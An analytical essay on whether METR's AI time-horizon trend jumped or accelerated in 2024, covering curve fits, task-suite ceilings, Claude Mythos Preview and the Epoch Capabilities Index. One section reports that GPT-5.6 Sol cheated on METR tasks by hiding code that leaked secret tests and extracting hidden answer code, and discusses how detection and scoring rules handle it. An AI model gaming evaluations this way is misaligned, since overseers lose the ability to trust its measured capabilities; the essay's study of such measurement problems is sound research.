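Opus 4.6 was probably a better model than GPT-5.2, and it improved greatly on Opus 4.5 in optimization tasks. The evidence for a jump in its overall time horizon is much weaker. Most of the excess over the trend disappears under the best-predicting curve, and there is none at the 80% success level. Even the standard estimate of 12 hours is about 1.5 times what the trend of doubling every 131 days predicted, and it would have to be nearly twice the prediction to rule out noise.

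## Was the speed-up of 2024 a jump, a bend or a gradual acceleration?

A speed-up across many releases is easier to establish than a jump at a single release. Most analyses of METR's data find that time horizons have grown faster since some point in 2024 than they did before, but they differ on the form of the change. Horizons may have jumped once, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering) came out. The growth rate may have increased at some date and stayed at its new value. Or growth may have been accelerating all along, with no distinct change in 2024.

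A jump raises time horizons once but leaves their doubling time at about seven months. A bend shortens the doubling time once, and gradual acceleration keeps shortening it.

### Five shapes

In the formulas below, H is the horizon, t is time in years, and y is log₂ H, so y rises by one each time the horizon doubles.

| Shape | Formula | Constants to estimate | What happened in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
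| One line | y = a + bt | 2 | Nothing unusual |
| Two lines that meet | y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ) | 4 | A bend at date τ |
| Two separate lines | y = a₁ + b₁t for one group of models, y = a₂ + b₂t for the other | 4 | A level shift, a bend or both |
| Smooth acceleration | y = a + bt + ct² | 3 | One stage of a longer acceleration |
| S-curve | H = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁t + δ₂)) | 3 | Part of a rise that later levels off at γ |

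The term max(0, t − τ) is zero before the break and equals the years since the break afterwards, so c is the change in the growth rate. Fitting two separate lines allows for a jump, which lines that meet at the break can't show. If the separate lines' slopes b₁ and b₂ are equal, the change is a pure level shift.

### How to choose between curves

A more flexible curve fits better even if it only follows noise, so the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for each constant:

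BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of releases, k is the number of constants, and S is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the curve. The curve with the lowest BIC is preferred. Replacing one line with two that meet at a bend requires two more constants, which add 2 × ln 14, or 5.3, to the BIC for the 14 record releases. The bend therefore lowers the BIC only if it reduces S by at least 31%. A similar measure, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), adds 2 per constant instead of ln n, so the bend has to reduce S by only 25%.

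Both criteria favour a bend somewhat too easily. They assume that the errors of different releases are independent, although all the models attempted the same tasks. They also count the break date as one ordinary parameter, but an analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the best-fitting one has many chances to fit noise.

Another way to compare curves is to fit them to early releases and see how well they predict later ones. This needs no penalty for extra constants, but it needs enough releases to both fit and test the curves. Kwa and colleagues had only 12 leading models, and a straight line explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of their horizons. They considered more flexible curves too likely to overfit, and recommended a formal test for a change in slope if growth stayed fast.

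Evidence against a single line could come from a smooth acceleration as well as from a break. If y follows the smooth quadratic exactly, two lines that meet in the middle of the period remove 15/16 (94%) of the single line's squared error. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) describes the same problem in climate data. If a trend steepens smoothly, a test for a break will reject the straight line once the series is long enough, and over short periods a break and a smooth acceleration may be hard to tell apart.

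### When did the trend break?

An analyst on a discussion forum fitted METR's record horizons since 2019 with a single line and with two lines that meet at a break. The two-line fit had the lower (better) BIC. To check whether this depended on a few models, the analyst repeated the fit a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the releases. The median break date was late April 2024 (2024.31). Half the dates were between late February and early May 2024, but 5% were at the start of 2023 or earlier.

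OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, more than four months after the median estimate of when the trend broke. The analyst noted that several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend, but still considered reasoning the most likely cause. The alternatives seemed less plausible, because training on human ratings of answers dates from 2022 and a trade secret that permanently changed the trend would probably have leaked.

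Some readers doubted that anyone could date the break so precisely. One with long experience of such fits warned that the position of a break is often unstable, especially when the two slopes are similar. The dates in the deletion test were fairly close together, but the test understates the uncertainty because its samples share most of their points. Doubling the spread, the usual correction when deleting a fifth of the data, widens the range of the middle half of the dates from two and a half months to about five. No model set a record between November 2023 and the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so the fit also places the break in a period with no data points.

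Another reader called BIC arbitrary and preferred to start from explicit odds, for example four to one in favour of a single line, and update them. A BIC difference of D against the single line multiplies the odds against it by roughly e^(D/2), so someone starting at four to one would need a difference of about 2.8 to reach even odds.

Assuming that the two trend lines meet can also make the break look too early. If a jump of J doublings coincides with a rise in the growth rate from b₁ to b₂ doublings a year, the lines cross J/(b₂ − b₁) years before the jump. For example, if the doubling time fell from seven months to four when o1-preview came out in September, and the time horizon also jumped by half a doubling (a factor of 1.4), the lines would cross in late April. An April break is therefore compatible with a modest jump in September.

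Other analyses of METR's data also find a break in 2024, but they differ on the month. The forum post *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* puts it in March for the 50% horizon and in April for the 80% horizon. It finds that two lines fit better than a single line or a quadratic, as judged by AIC. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in October, after o1-preview. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a break in April, but in ECI scores rather than time horizons.

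Estimates of the size of the change differ even more. Epoch found that the growth rate of METR's horizons rose by 40% at the break it placed in October. Korenblit, a commenter, fitted a bend in early 2024 at which the rate rose more than sevenfold, from 0.41 to 3.14. The choice of early data probably explains part of this gap. On TH1.1 the record hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so a line through those models is almost flat and any later growth looks like a huge acceleration. Korenblit also calculated that a combined prediction should give the bend 64% of the weight and the single line the rest, and called this "a lean, not a clear win".

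### Epoch's forecasting test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the broadest comparison of these shapes. It covers four measures: METR's TH1.1 horizons on a logarithmic scale, the ECI, and two indices that Epoch built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning programming problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single line, and another was a broken line that was replaced by a single line if BIC didn't favour the break. A third, the "reasoning split", gave reasoning models and other models separate lines. The other five accelerate smoothly and are listed here from slowest to fastest.

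| Curve | Formula for y | How the growth rate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

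Kwa and colleagues give a reason to consider an infinite growth rate. An AI that could complete every task human experts can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If developers ever build one, horizons will have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before then.

For METR's horizons, Epoch first fitted each curve to the releases up to January 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added the later releases to the fitted data one at a time, predicting again after each, until the series ended. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off, a period Epoch had chosen in advance.

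Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit best across METR's horizons, the ECI and the mathematics index. In these fits, reasoning models start with a one-off jump over the other models and then improve two to three times as fast, which suggests that 2024 brought both a jump and a bend.

To test the ranking, Epoch left out each release in turn or, when it used daily values, each tenth of the period. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. Several accelerating curves qualified on each individual measure. The study is therefore strong evidence that growth since 2023 has not followed one straight line, but much weaker evidence of a jump.

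Two features of the comparison also make the jump less certain. The reasoning split relies on hindsight, because a forecaster at the start of 2024 would have had no reason to give reasoning models their own line. Also, none of the eight curves allows all models to jump at the same date. The reasoning split differs from the broken line both by permitting a jump and by sorting models by type instead of date, so its better score could come from either difference.

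The three measures are also not fully independent. Epoch notes that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that the acceleration on both the ECI and METR's chart could be a shared measurement artefact, because the choice of benchmarks depends on what current models can do. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which the 2024 models crossed, is one possible source of distortion on METR's chart, although Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores rose just as fast.

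#### Allowing for more frequent releases

Developers can make progress look faster just by releasing models more often. Suppose AI capability doubles every six months. If a new model comes out once a year, the best public model is six months old on average. If one comes out every two months, the average age is one month. That five-month difference equals 0.8 doublings, or a factor of 1.8. An analyst who plotted the best model available on each day would see a level shift, even though capability had grown at the same rate.

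Epoch avoided this by drawing straight lines between consecutive record releases and reading off a value for each day. In the example, every release lies on the steady trend, so the lines between them do too, and the false level shift disappears.

Frequent releases cause a second problem when errors are averaged over releases, because a quarter with six releases counts six times as much as a quarter with one. Epoch therefore also averaged the errors over days. In a separate check, it used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. Its broad conclusions were the same each time.

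#### The measure without a speed-up

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code there and can't use external tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, the speed-up of 2024 was partly specific to the kind of work developers trained their models on, and METR's tasks, which let agents run commands and correct their mistakes, are much closer to that work.

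The result could also mean very little, because a change in slope would have been hard to detect. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and Epoch's first test forecast on it starts in January 2025, when such models were already available.

### Four curves that agree about the past

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses the passes and failures to estimate the difficulty of every task, the ability of every model and the trend in ability together, rather than fitting a trend to horizons that have already been calculated. It tries four trends: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off.

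The author compared the four models by how much probability each gave to results left out of the fit. On the TH1.1 data the scores differed by at most about six points, and the author concluded that all four fit equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The table gives each model's average predicted date, with the 95% range in brackets, for the 50% horizon to reach one month and 125 years. The author took the 125-year level from a forecast of fully automated programming.

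| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The straight line reaches the one-month horizon ten months later than the quadratic, and the 125-year horizon two and a half years later. The true uncertainty is larger than these ranges, because the reanalysis treats the human times as exact. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at some date, but the data gave no information about that date. The power law allowed for slower than exponential growth, but the data did not support this.

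These results don't contradict Epoch's, because the TH1.1 data in the reanalysis begin at about the time of the change and so mostly show the shape of growth after it. A METR researcher replied that METR has results back to 2019, and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best. When the author added the older data, the four scores were even closer together, within about three points, but the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet formed a visible kink that no single smooth trend fit well. The author had not fitted a broken line, and Korenblit's bend was an attempt to do so.

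The data therefore provide more evidence about whether growth changed around 2024 than about whether it has kept accelerating since. The second question matters more for forecasts, and the answer depends largely on the forecaster's prior assumptions.

### Could the curve be levelling off?

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to 15 record releases, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that its steepest point, the inflection, fell on 6 June 2025. They meant to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a forecast of their own.

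METR rejects S-curves because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. An S-curve lies below its matching exponential by the fraction H/γ, the horizon's share of the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling it is only 10% lower, far less than the error in any measured horizon. The gap reaches a factor of two only at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling.

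METR's reply doesn't fully answer Ge and colleagues' claim that the inflection is in the past, but later releases can test the claim because it fixes the curve's ceiling. In June 2025 the record on TH1 was about 100 minutes, so the ceiling of the fitted curve must be about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in their data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, though with a very wide confidence interval. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on TH1.1. The change of suite lengthened the horizons of 2025 models by at most 55%, which would raise the ceiling only to a little over five hours, so the simple S-curve has failed.

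The S-curve fit the earlier data so well in large part because of how Ge and colleagues measured the errors. It typically missed the horizons by 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the S-curve to horizons in minutes, while METR fits to logarithms. In minutes, a 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts as much as putting GPT-4's horizon at 22 minutes instead of 5. The exponential growth before 2025 therefore hardly affects the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested all their curves on the data they had used to fit them.

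Their main proposal is a curve with two parts:

H = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

The factor b(t) is the capability of the underlying model, and r(t) is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own S-curve. In the fit, b passed its inflection in November 2024, shortly after o1-preview, and r was due to pass its own in June 2026. Reasoning therefore took over as the source of growth in the fit as growth from the underlying model began to slow.

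Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflections keeps growing until the last inflection and then levels off. Exponential growth could therefore come from a succession of separate technologies, and it would end if no new one arrived. The proof does not explain the speed-up, because on a logarithmic scale the slope of every S-curve falls steadily, and so does the slope of any product of them. The two-part curve can speed up because of the 1 in its second factor, which lets reasoning add nothing at first and then contribute new growth.

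The two-part curve is harder to test than the simple one, because it gives nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential trend until July 2026. According to accounts of METR's November 2026 update, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The accounts give no sign of a plateau, but they don't rule one out on other kinds of work or at a later date.

### Reasoning, computation or training?

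Even if reasoning models do follow a separate line, reasoning itself may not be the cause. Epoch says its two groups are not a clean division, because several things changed within the same few months. Models began to write out long chains of reasoning, they used more computation for each answer (inference compute) as a result, and developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning after the initial training. o1 combined all three changes, so we can't tell from its release date which of them mattered.

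Sorting models by whether they have a reasoning mode, instead of by date, helps only if both types come out over the same period. Among record-setting models, the two types barely overlap. Of the record releases that Ge and colleagues list after o1-preview, only the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no reasoning mode. Epoch includes models that set no record and finds that the ECI frontier rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. But the leading developers have put most of their effort into reasoning models since late 2024, which may be part of the reason the others have fallen behind.

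Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best evidence that something besides reasoning contributed to the 2024 speed-up. Kwa and colleagues report average success rates on HCAST, a set of software tasks that accounts for most of the tasks longer than one minute in the original suite.

| Model | Released | Average success on HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 23% |
| GPT-4, November version | Nov 2023 | 30% |
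| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 38% |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | Oct 2024 | 46% |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 54% |

Success rates didn't improve between November 2023 and May 2024. They then rose by eight percentage points in five weeks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no built-in reasoning, and its October version did slightly better than o1-preview. METR's engineers had spent two to three weeks improving the June version's performance, much longer than they spent on most models, which may have widened its lead over GPT-4o. The October version didn't have this advantage. Forum commenters suspected that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on programming tasks for both versions. That would suggest training was the common cause of the gains, but the commenters were guessing from the results.

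More inference compute alone doesn't seem to explain the speed-up. Kwa and colleagues varied how much text the models could produce on each task. All the models they studied did better with more, but most stopped improving far below the limit. A longer attempt helps only if the model can make use of it, and the transcripts suggest that this ability had improved. Repeating actions that hadn't worked was the problem in 12 of 31 failed runs by the November version of GPT-4, but in only 2 of 32 by o1. Reinforcement learning and explicit reasoning could each have produced that change, and they may well depend on each other.

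The cause matters because these sources of growth may run out at different times. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 to developers scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low level. They could do this quickly only while it was a small part of their total computing costs. The author also mentions the view that growing inference compute was the main driver, which would make the fast growth temporary too. The author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

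If horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years, they would end up about ten times as long as if they had doubled every seven. If growth then returned to the old rate, the apparent bend would turn out to be a tenfold shift in level. To separate the causes of the speed-up, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. For instance, they could run the same model on METR's tasks with reasoning on and with it off, under the same limit on computation.

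## Can the strongest models of 2026 still be placed on the curve?

METR's task suite can barely measure the strongest models of 2026, which are needed to tell whether the faster growth since 2024 has continued. Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people 16 hours or longer, and another 26 take between 8 and 16 hours. METR therefore calls any measured horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

### How a model outgrows the task suite

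To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs easier tasks that the agent mostly passes and harder ones that it mostly fails. The failures on long tasks determine where the success curve falls, so once an agent passes most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends on the results of a handful of tasks.

Suppose a suite has 40 two-hour tasks and five 16-hour tasks, and an agent attempts each task once. It passes 36 of the two-hour tasks, which gives odds of success of 9 to 1. If it also passes three of the 16-hour tasks, its odds on those are 1.5 to 1. With only two task lengths, the fitted curve runs exactly through both results. The odds fall by a factor of 6 over the three doublings from 2 to 16 hours, and must fall by another factor of 1.5 to reach 1 to 1. At the same rate, that takes 3 × ln 1.5 / ln 6, or about 0.7 doublings, so the horizon is about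 26 hours.

The table gives the horizon for other results on the long tasks. The last row gives the probability of each result for an agent whose true horizon is 16 hours, which means it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each long task.

| 16-hour tasks passed | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated horizon | 7 h | 12 h | 26 h | 560 h | none |
| Probability | 16% | 31% | 31% | 16% | 3% |

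Passing three long tasks instead of two raises the estimated horizon from 12 hours to 26, and passing a fourth raises it to 560. If the agent passes all five, the curve never falls to 50%, so there is no horizon to report. When the agent has passed three long tasks, one more pass on a two-hour task makes the curve steeper and lowers the horizon, but only from 26 hours to 24.

More long tasks would make the estimate steadier. With fifty 16-hour tasks instead of five, passing 31 rather than 30 would raise the horizon only from 26 hours to 29. Tasks that take several days would help even more. The agent would fail most of them, so METR would no longer have to extend the curve beyond its data.

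METR's real suite has tasks of many lengths, so a single task has less influence than in this example. But the earlier rule, that one more pass multiplies a horizon by 2^(1/k) with k tasks per doubling of human time, assumes that the suite continues far beyond the agent's horizon. If the suite ends at tasks that the agent still fails a fraction f of the time, a longer horizon produces only that fraction of the extra passes it otherwise would. Each extra pass then multiplies the horizon by at least

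2^(1/(k × f))

With seven tasks per doubling and the slope of the curve held fixed, this factor is 1.10 if the agent fails nearly all of the longest tasks, 1.22 if it fails half of them, and 1.64 if it fails a fifth. METR's standard method estimates the slope from the same results, which can make the factor larger.

The ceiling also widens METR's confidence intervals. Some bootstrap samples contain mostly long tasks that the agent passed, which produces enormous horizon estimates. METR's Ajeya Cotra gives this as the reason for Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She thinks it is very hard to tell levels of capability apart in that range.

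### Claude Mythos Preview

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. On 8 May it published a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That is at least 1.3 times the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February.

The expected increase in time horizon depends slightly on which date is used for Mythos Preview. The end of March is 54 days after Opus 4.6, and METR's announcement is 92 days after it. Over those periods, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 if they doubled every 131 days, and by 1.5 to 2.0 if they doubled every 89 days. A horizon of exactly 16 hours would be about 1.3 times Opus 4.6's, which is on the slower trend or below it, depending on the date. A horizon of 55 hours would be 4.6 times Opus 4.6's, far above either trend.

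Even a precise-looking estimate for Mythos Preview could hardly have shown a jump. By the method used earlier for the 2025 releases, the two models' horizons would have to differ by a factor of 3.1 to be significantly different at an error correlation of 0.5, or by 2.1 at a correlation of 0.8. Mythos Preview would therefore need a horizon of about 37 hours at the lower correlation or 26 hours at the higher one. To exceed the trend significantly as well, it would need at least 34 hours even at the higher correlation, but the longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours.

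Mythos Preview's confidence interval is narrower than Opus 4.6's, although the model is closer to the task suite's ceiling. The narrower interval doesn't make its horizon more reliable, because the bootstrap only resamples tasks in the suite and can't show how the model would do on tasks of 50 or 100 hours.

Errors in the human completion times add to the uncertainty. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's measured horizon is 16 hours, its true horizon could then be 7 hours or 37 hours.

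The announcement caused alarm on social media. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" the graph, meaning METR could no longer measure the limits of AI capabilities. Others extended the exponential curve far into the future. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the suite is nearly exhausted only at the "arbitrary 50% success level". He argued that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95% success. He added that Mythos Preview was not far off the trend on the broader ECI.

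Marcus is right that the horizon is much shorter when a higher success rate is required. METR's shared-slope fit implies a slope of 0.84. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a horizon of about 3 hours at 80% success, half an hour at 95% and four minutes at 99%. The suite has many tasks of those lengths.

But measuring horizons at higher success rates brings other problems. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. It would also be more sensitive to faulty tasks, since a few unfair failures matter much more when an agent is allowed only one failure in a hundred runs. The 80% horizon is more practical but, as with Opus 4.6, it is uncertain and can miss an advance confined to hard tasks.

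Wildeford was worried about the tool used to measure time horizons, and METR's own warning supports him for horizons at 50% success. Neither his remark nor METR's figure shows that Mythos Preview departed from the trend.

### What a lower bound can show

Statisticians call a measurement "censored" if they know only that the true value exceeds some limit. A censored horizon can still show a jump if that limit is far above the value the trend predicts. For example, a horizon of "at least 16 hours" in 2023, when GPT-4's was a few minutes, would have been enough to show a jump without an exact figure.

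By spring 2026, however, the trend itself had reached the 16-hour limit. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a trend that doubles every 131 days passes 16 hours on 31 March 2026, and one that doubles every 89 days passes it in mid-March. After that, METR would have to report "at least 16 hours" both for a model exactly on the trend and for one with ten times the trend's time horizon.

The estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon may be too high, which would make this comparison too strict. If we start instead from GPT-5.2's 6 hours in December 2025, the 131-day trend predicts about 11 hours for the end of March and 13 for 8 May. A horizon of 16 hours would be 1.2 to 1.5 times the prediction, which is still well within the measurement error.

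The lower bound is also not firm, because METR's interval extends down to 8.5 hours. Even 8.5 hours would be evidence against a halt in growth. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, and at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, the record would have reached 8 to 9 hours by spring 2026. Mythos Preview's result therefore suggests that growth continued at about the long-run rate or faster, but it can't show whether the faster rate since 2024 continued or increased again.

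A trend fit can include a censored model by calculating how probable a horizon above 16 hours would be under each possible trend. When several trends already predict horizons far above that limit, the probability is close to 1 for all of them, so the new model hardly helps to choose between them. Plotting each such model at exactly 16 hours would instead create a false plateau, caused by the task suite's limit.

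### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem because it often cheated. In a report dated 26 June 2026, METR (2026) therefore gave three estimates of its time horizon from one set of runs. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

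METR counts such a run as a failure by default, but it also made one estimate with these runs left out and another with them counted as successes. The last two columns of the table compare each estimate with Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon and with the 25 hours expected on 26 June if the horizon doubled every 131 days after Opus 4.6.

| Runs with cheating | Horizon | 95% interval | Ratio to Opus 4.6 | Ratio to trend |
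|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 h | 5–40 h | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Left out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Counted as successes | over 270 h | – | over 22 | over 10 |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours and no new record. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places that estimate roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. If cheating counts as success, the horizon is nearly seven working weeks, the largest jump in the history of the chart. If METR excludes the runs with cheating, the estimate is well above the trend, but its interval runs from half the predicted value to more than five working years, so it is compatible with steady growth, a slowdown or an enormous jump.

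The rules give such different answers because each makes a different assumption about what the model would have done without cheating:

- Counting the run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. The estimate is too low if it sometimes could have.
- Counting it as a success assumes that the model always could have. The estimate then includes skill at finding loopholes, and is too high as a measure of the intended work.
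- Leaving the run out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on other tasks of the same length. If it cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve, the remaining results make it look too capable.

Excluding runs also left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that most affect the horizon estimate.

The earlier invented suite shows how a few cheating runs can produce this spread. Suppose the agent passes two of the five 16-hour tasks honestly, cheats on two and fails one. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives two passes out of five and a horizon of 12 hours. Excluding them gives two out of three and 42 hours, and counting them as successes gives four out of five and 560 hours. If the two cheating runs were on tasks much shorter than the agent's horizon, they would hardly change the estimate.

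METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may well be right, and it is a reason not to take the 270 hours literally. But because METR based it partly on the trend, it isn't independent evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol followed the trend.

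Cheating also affects comparisons between releases. METR detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct, one of its standard scaffolds. A later model with the same ability that attempted the tasks honestly could have a measured horizon several times longer under the standard rule. More cheating could also hide a real improvement in ability. METR says the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so even a change in the instructions could make the measured horizon jump.

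The results also depend on how well METR detects cheating. It flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review them before any scores are changed. Any cheating they miss still counts as success. Near the ceiling, one undetected case on a long task could lengthen a horizon by many hours.

### Since the summer of 2026

Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to METR's chart at the start of September 2026. Later that month, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that used five tasks chosen to help assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. The five tasks don't cover a wide enough range of lengths to place the model on the time-horizon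 curve.

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues returned to time horizons with longer tasks, and the title describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's account gives no horizon for Opus 5.5 or for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September. It reports continued exponential growth but doesn't show whether either model was a step above the trend.

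Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but timing professionals on them takes even more hours than on eight-hour tasks. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, almost a working month.

METR could still help establish in retrospect whether Mythos Preview was a jump by running it and Opus 4.6 on the same extended suite, with enough tasks on which both models usually fail.

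## Do other measures and unreleased models show the same changes?

Most of the measurement problems so far come from METR's own tasks. If AI models really improved abruptly at some release, or began improving faster after some date, the change should also appear in measures with different tasks and sources of error.

Nearly all the available measures, including METR's suite, use tasks that a program can score. Agreement between them can therefore show that a change wasn't an accident of METR's suite, but not that it extends to other kinds of work. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

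### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

One benchmark can't follow AI models for long, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. The ECI joins 37 benchmarks into a single scale, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

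score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. This is the same kind of curve as METR's success curve, but the difficulty comes from the models' own scores instead of human times. The fitting procedure looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores together.

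The method can compare models that never took the same benchmark. Suppose α is 1 on two benchmarks. On the first, model A scores 50% and model B scores 80%. Their odds of success are 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, so B is ln 4, or about 1.4 units, above A. On the second, harder benchmark, B scores 20% and model C scores 50%, so C is about 1.4 units above B and 2.8 above A. Epoch stretches and shifts the resulting scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

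Errors in such links can look like a jump. If B's developer had trained it on the first benchmark's questions, B's score there would be too high. The calculation would then place B, C and every later model that connects to A only through B too far above A, which would look like a level shift. With 37 overlapping benchmarks, one faulty link distorts the results much less than in this example.

The ECI doesn't use human completion times, so errors in those times can't affect it. As a rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a straight line on the ECI would also be a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart.

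### The record across all developers

The *Rosetta Stone* paper found that the record ECI score rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. The same speed-up would shorten METR's long-run doubling time from seven months to about three and a half. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or roughly three to four months, so the two measures show a change of about the same size at about the same time. In April 2026, Epoch compared fitted curves and also found a speed-up on both measures.

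Since then the ECI record has risen fairly steadily. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that it has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows four leading models from Epoch's tables. Their scores differ slightly between editions of those tables.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 125.8 | – |
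| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150 | 11.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 167 | 15.8 |

The last two rates seem to show another speed-up after GPT-5, but the evidence is weak. If GPT-5's score were two points too low compared with the others, the true rates would be 14.5 and 14, so there would be no speed-up.

Combining all developers also hides a difference between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 break in the ECI record was a break in OpenAI's progress. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast, overtook the others and held the record for a while, so the record followed OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models also began to improve about twice as fast, but not until late 2025, and that break is visible in the ordinary ECI for public models.

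If this is right, each company sped up once, at a different time, and neither change was a sudden advance by the whole industry. nostalgebraist suggests that the common cause was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later than OpenAI. But the data on any one company are sparse and noisy, so a break in one company's trend is harder to date than a break in the combined record.

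### Horizons in cybersecurity and other fields

The UK AI Security Institute estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, and its results point in the same direction as the ECI. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports an early estimate that these horizons doubled every eight months and a later estimate of every 4.7 months, which is 1.7 times as fast. Two models then scored above both trends. The institute is cautious about calling this a new trend. The two high results could reflect a one-time jump, the start of faster growth, or models that are unusually good at this kind of task. METR's suite also contains many cybersecurity tasks, so the two measures overlap in subject even where their tasks differ.

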